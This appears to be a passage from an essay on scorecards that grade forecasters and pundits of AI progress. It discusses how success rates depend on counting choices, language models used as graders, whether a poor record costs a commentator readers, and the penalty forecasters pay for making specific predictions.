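The same verdicts can produce very different success rates. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside scorecard of the scenario whose authors also measured its pace themselves, lists 53 predictions. It classes 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, and 22 as emerging or not yet testable. The success rate is 26% if only confirmed predictions count, 51% if those on track or ahead of schedule also count, and 87% if the 22 emerging or not yet testable predictions are then excluded.

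### Letting AI do the grading

Several of these scorecards relied on language models. Harris had Anthropic's Claude check the essay's claims and Google's Gemini criticize the results, and AI Prophecy Index labels its verdicts "AI-assisted". A model can read everything a commentator has published, so the grader doesn't have to depend on the quotations critics have kept.

This doesn't remove the need for judgment, as the opposite verdicts on Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast show. Published figures could support either answer, depending on what counts as AI revenue. Luu also found that ChatGPT sometimes misread a post in a way that would have made Zitron wrong. When ChatGPT and Claude checked Luu's finished article, they found some real errors, but ChatGPT also objected to jokes. Luu thought such checks had improved from nearly useless to "halfway decent" in a year.

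A good test would be to have models judge predictions that people have already judged carefully. Open Philanthropy describes one suitable set, 100 technology forecasts from a 1967 book about the year 2000. Eight experts rated them independently on a five-point scale. If a model disagreed with the panel no more than the experts disagreed among themselves, its verdicts would be about as trustworthy as theirs.

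### Whether a bad record costs anyone readers

There are few signs that commentators with bad records lose readers, jobs or invitations, as the makers of scorecards hope they will. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes pundits who were certain that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and were giving opinions again soon after they were proved wrong. Lindsey Graham, one of the lowest scorers in the Hamilton study, won reelection to the Senate in 2014 and 2020, though voters don't choose senators for their forecasting ability.

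Luu thinks audiences hardly ever check commentators' track records. People still cite Kurzweil's 86% figure as fact, four years after Luu disputed it. Zitron's defenders on internet forums said that he was "just early", that he had never made the predictions, or that his critics never addressed his arguments, often in threads where critics already had. But readers who quietly gave up on Zitron wouldn't appear in those discussions, and Luu believes that careful readers tend to dismiss him quickly.

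Better evidence comes from sports. *Pundits better confident that the truth* studied people who predicted games on Twitter, where following another person is free, so follower counts show what audiences like. Confidence won more followers than accuracy did. Sports fans find out who was right within hours, so if accuracy matters less than confidence even to them, it probably matters less still to people reading predictions about AI in 2040.

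After several of his predictions failed, Zitron wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu noticed fewer dated claims afterward. Luu suspects that the failures were the reason, in which case checking Zitron's predictions mainly led him to make ones that are harder to check.

Some forecasters seem to benefit from having their predictions graded. The *State of AI Report* advertises its record, including its misses, by pointing out that most commentary on AI is never graded. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra graded ten of her own forecasts five months early, after noticing that AI was improving faster than she had expected. Both chose to be graded and have readers who value this kind of honesty. To test how scorecards affect other commentators, someone could grade 100 of them, publish the results for 50 chosen at random, and compare the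 two groups' followers and television appearances a year later.

### The cost of being precise

A scorecard that counts hits and misses penalizes forecasters for making specific predictions. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a certain company will release a certain kind of product by a certain month. If each of the three details has an independent 80% chance of being right, the whole prediction has only a 51% chance. A rival who predicts only that someone will eventually release such a product is almost sure to be right, but tells people much less.

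Making few predictions is also safe. Kathleen Parker made only six testable predictions in 20 columns. She got four right and hedged two, which put her in Hamilton's "Good" category. Caplan's perfect record in public bets comes largely from waiting for other people to make extreme claims and betting against them. Luu thinks this method is useful but points out that it will never predict a big change until the change is already very likely. Graders could reduce the advantage of vagueness by also publishing how many of a commentator's statements were too vague to test.

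Better grading still wouldn't score commentators' probabilities of catastrophe. The AI scorecards mostly cover claims about capabilities, revenue and dates. Only three of the 59 forecasts that the *State of AI Report* has sorted by topic were about safety. AI Prophecy Index lists Cotra's warning that training could teach models to deceive more carefully, but treats it as unresolved.

A 10% estimate of catastrophe doesn't fit the scorecards' categories. On Hamilton's scale, Hinton's 10% to 20% would count as a prediction that extinction won't happen, so he would earn a point if thirty years passed without it. An archive of failed predictions could list the same estimate as a false alarm. Neither verdict would reflect the number itself, so neither could show whether 10% was a better estimate than 1%.
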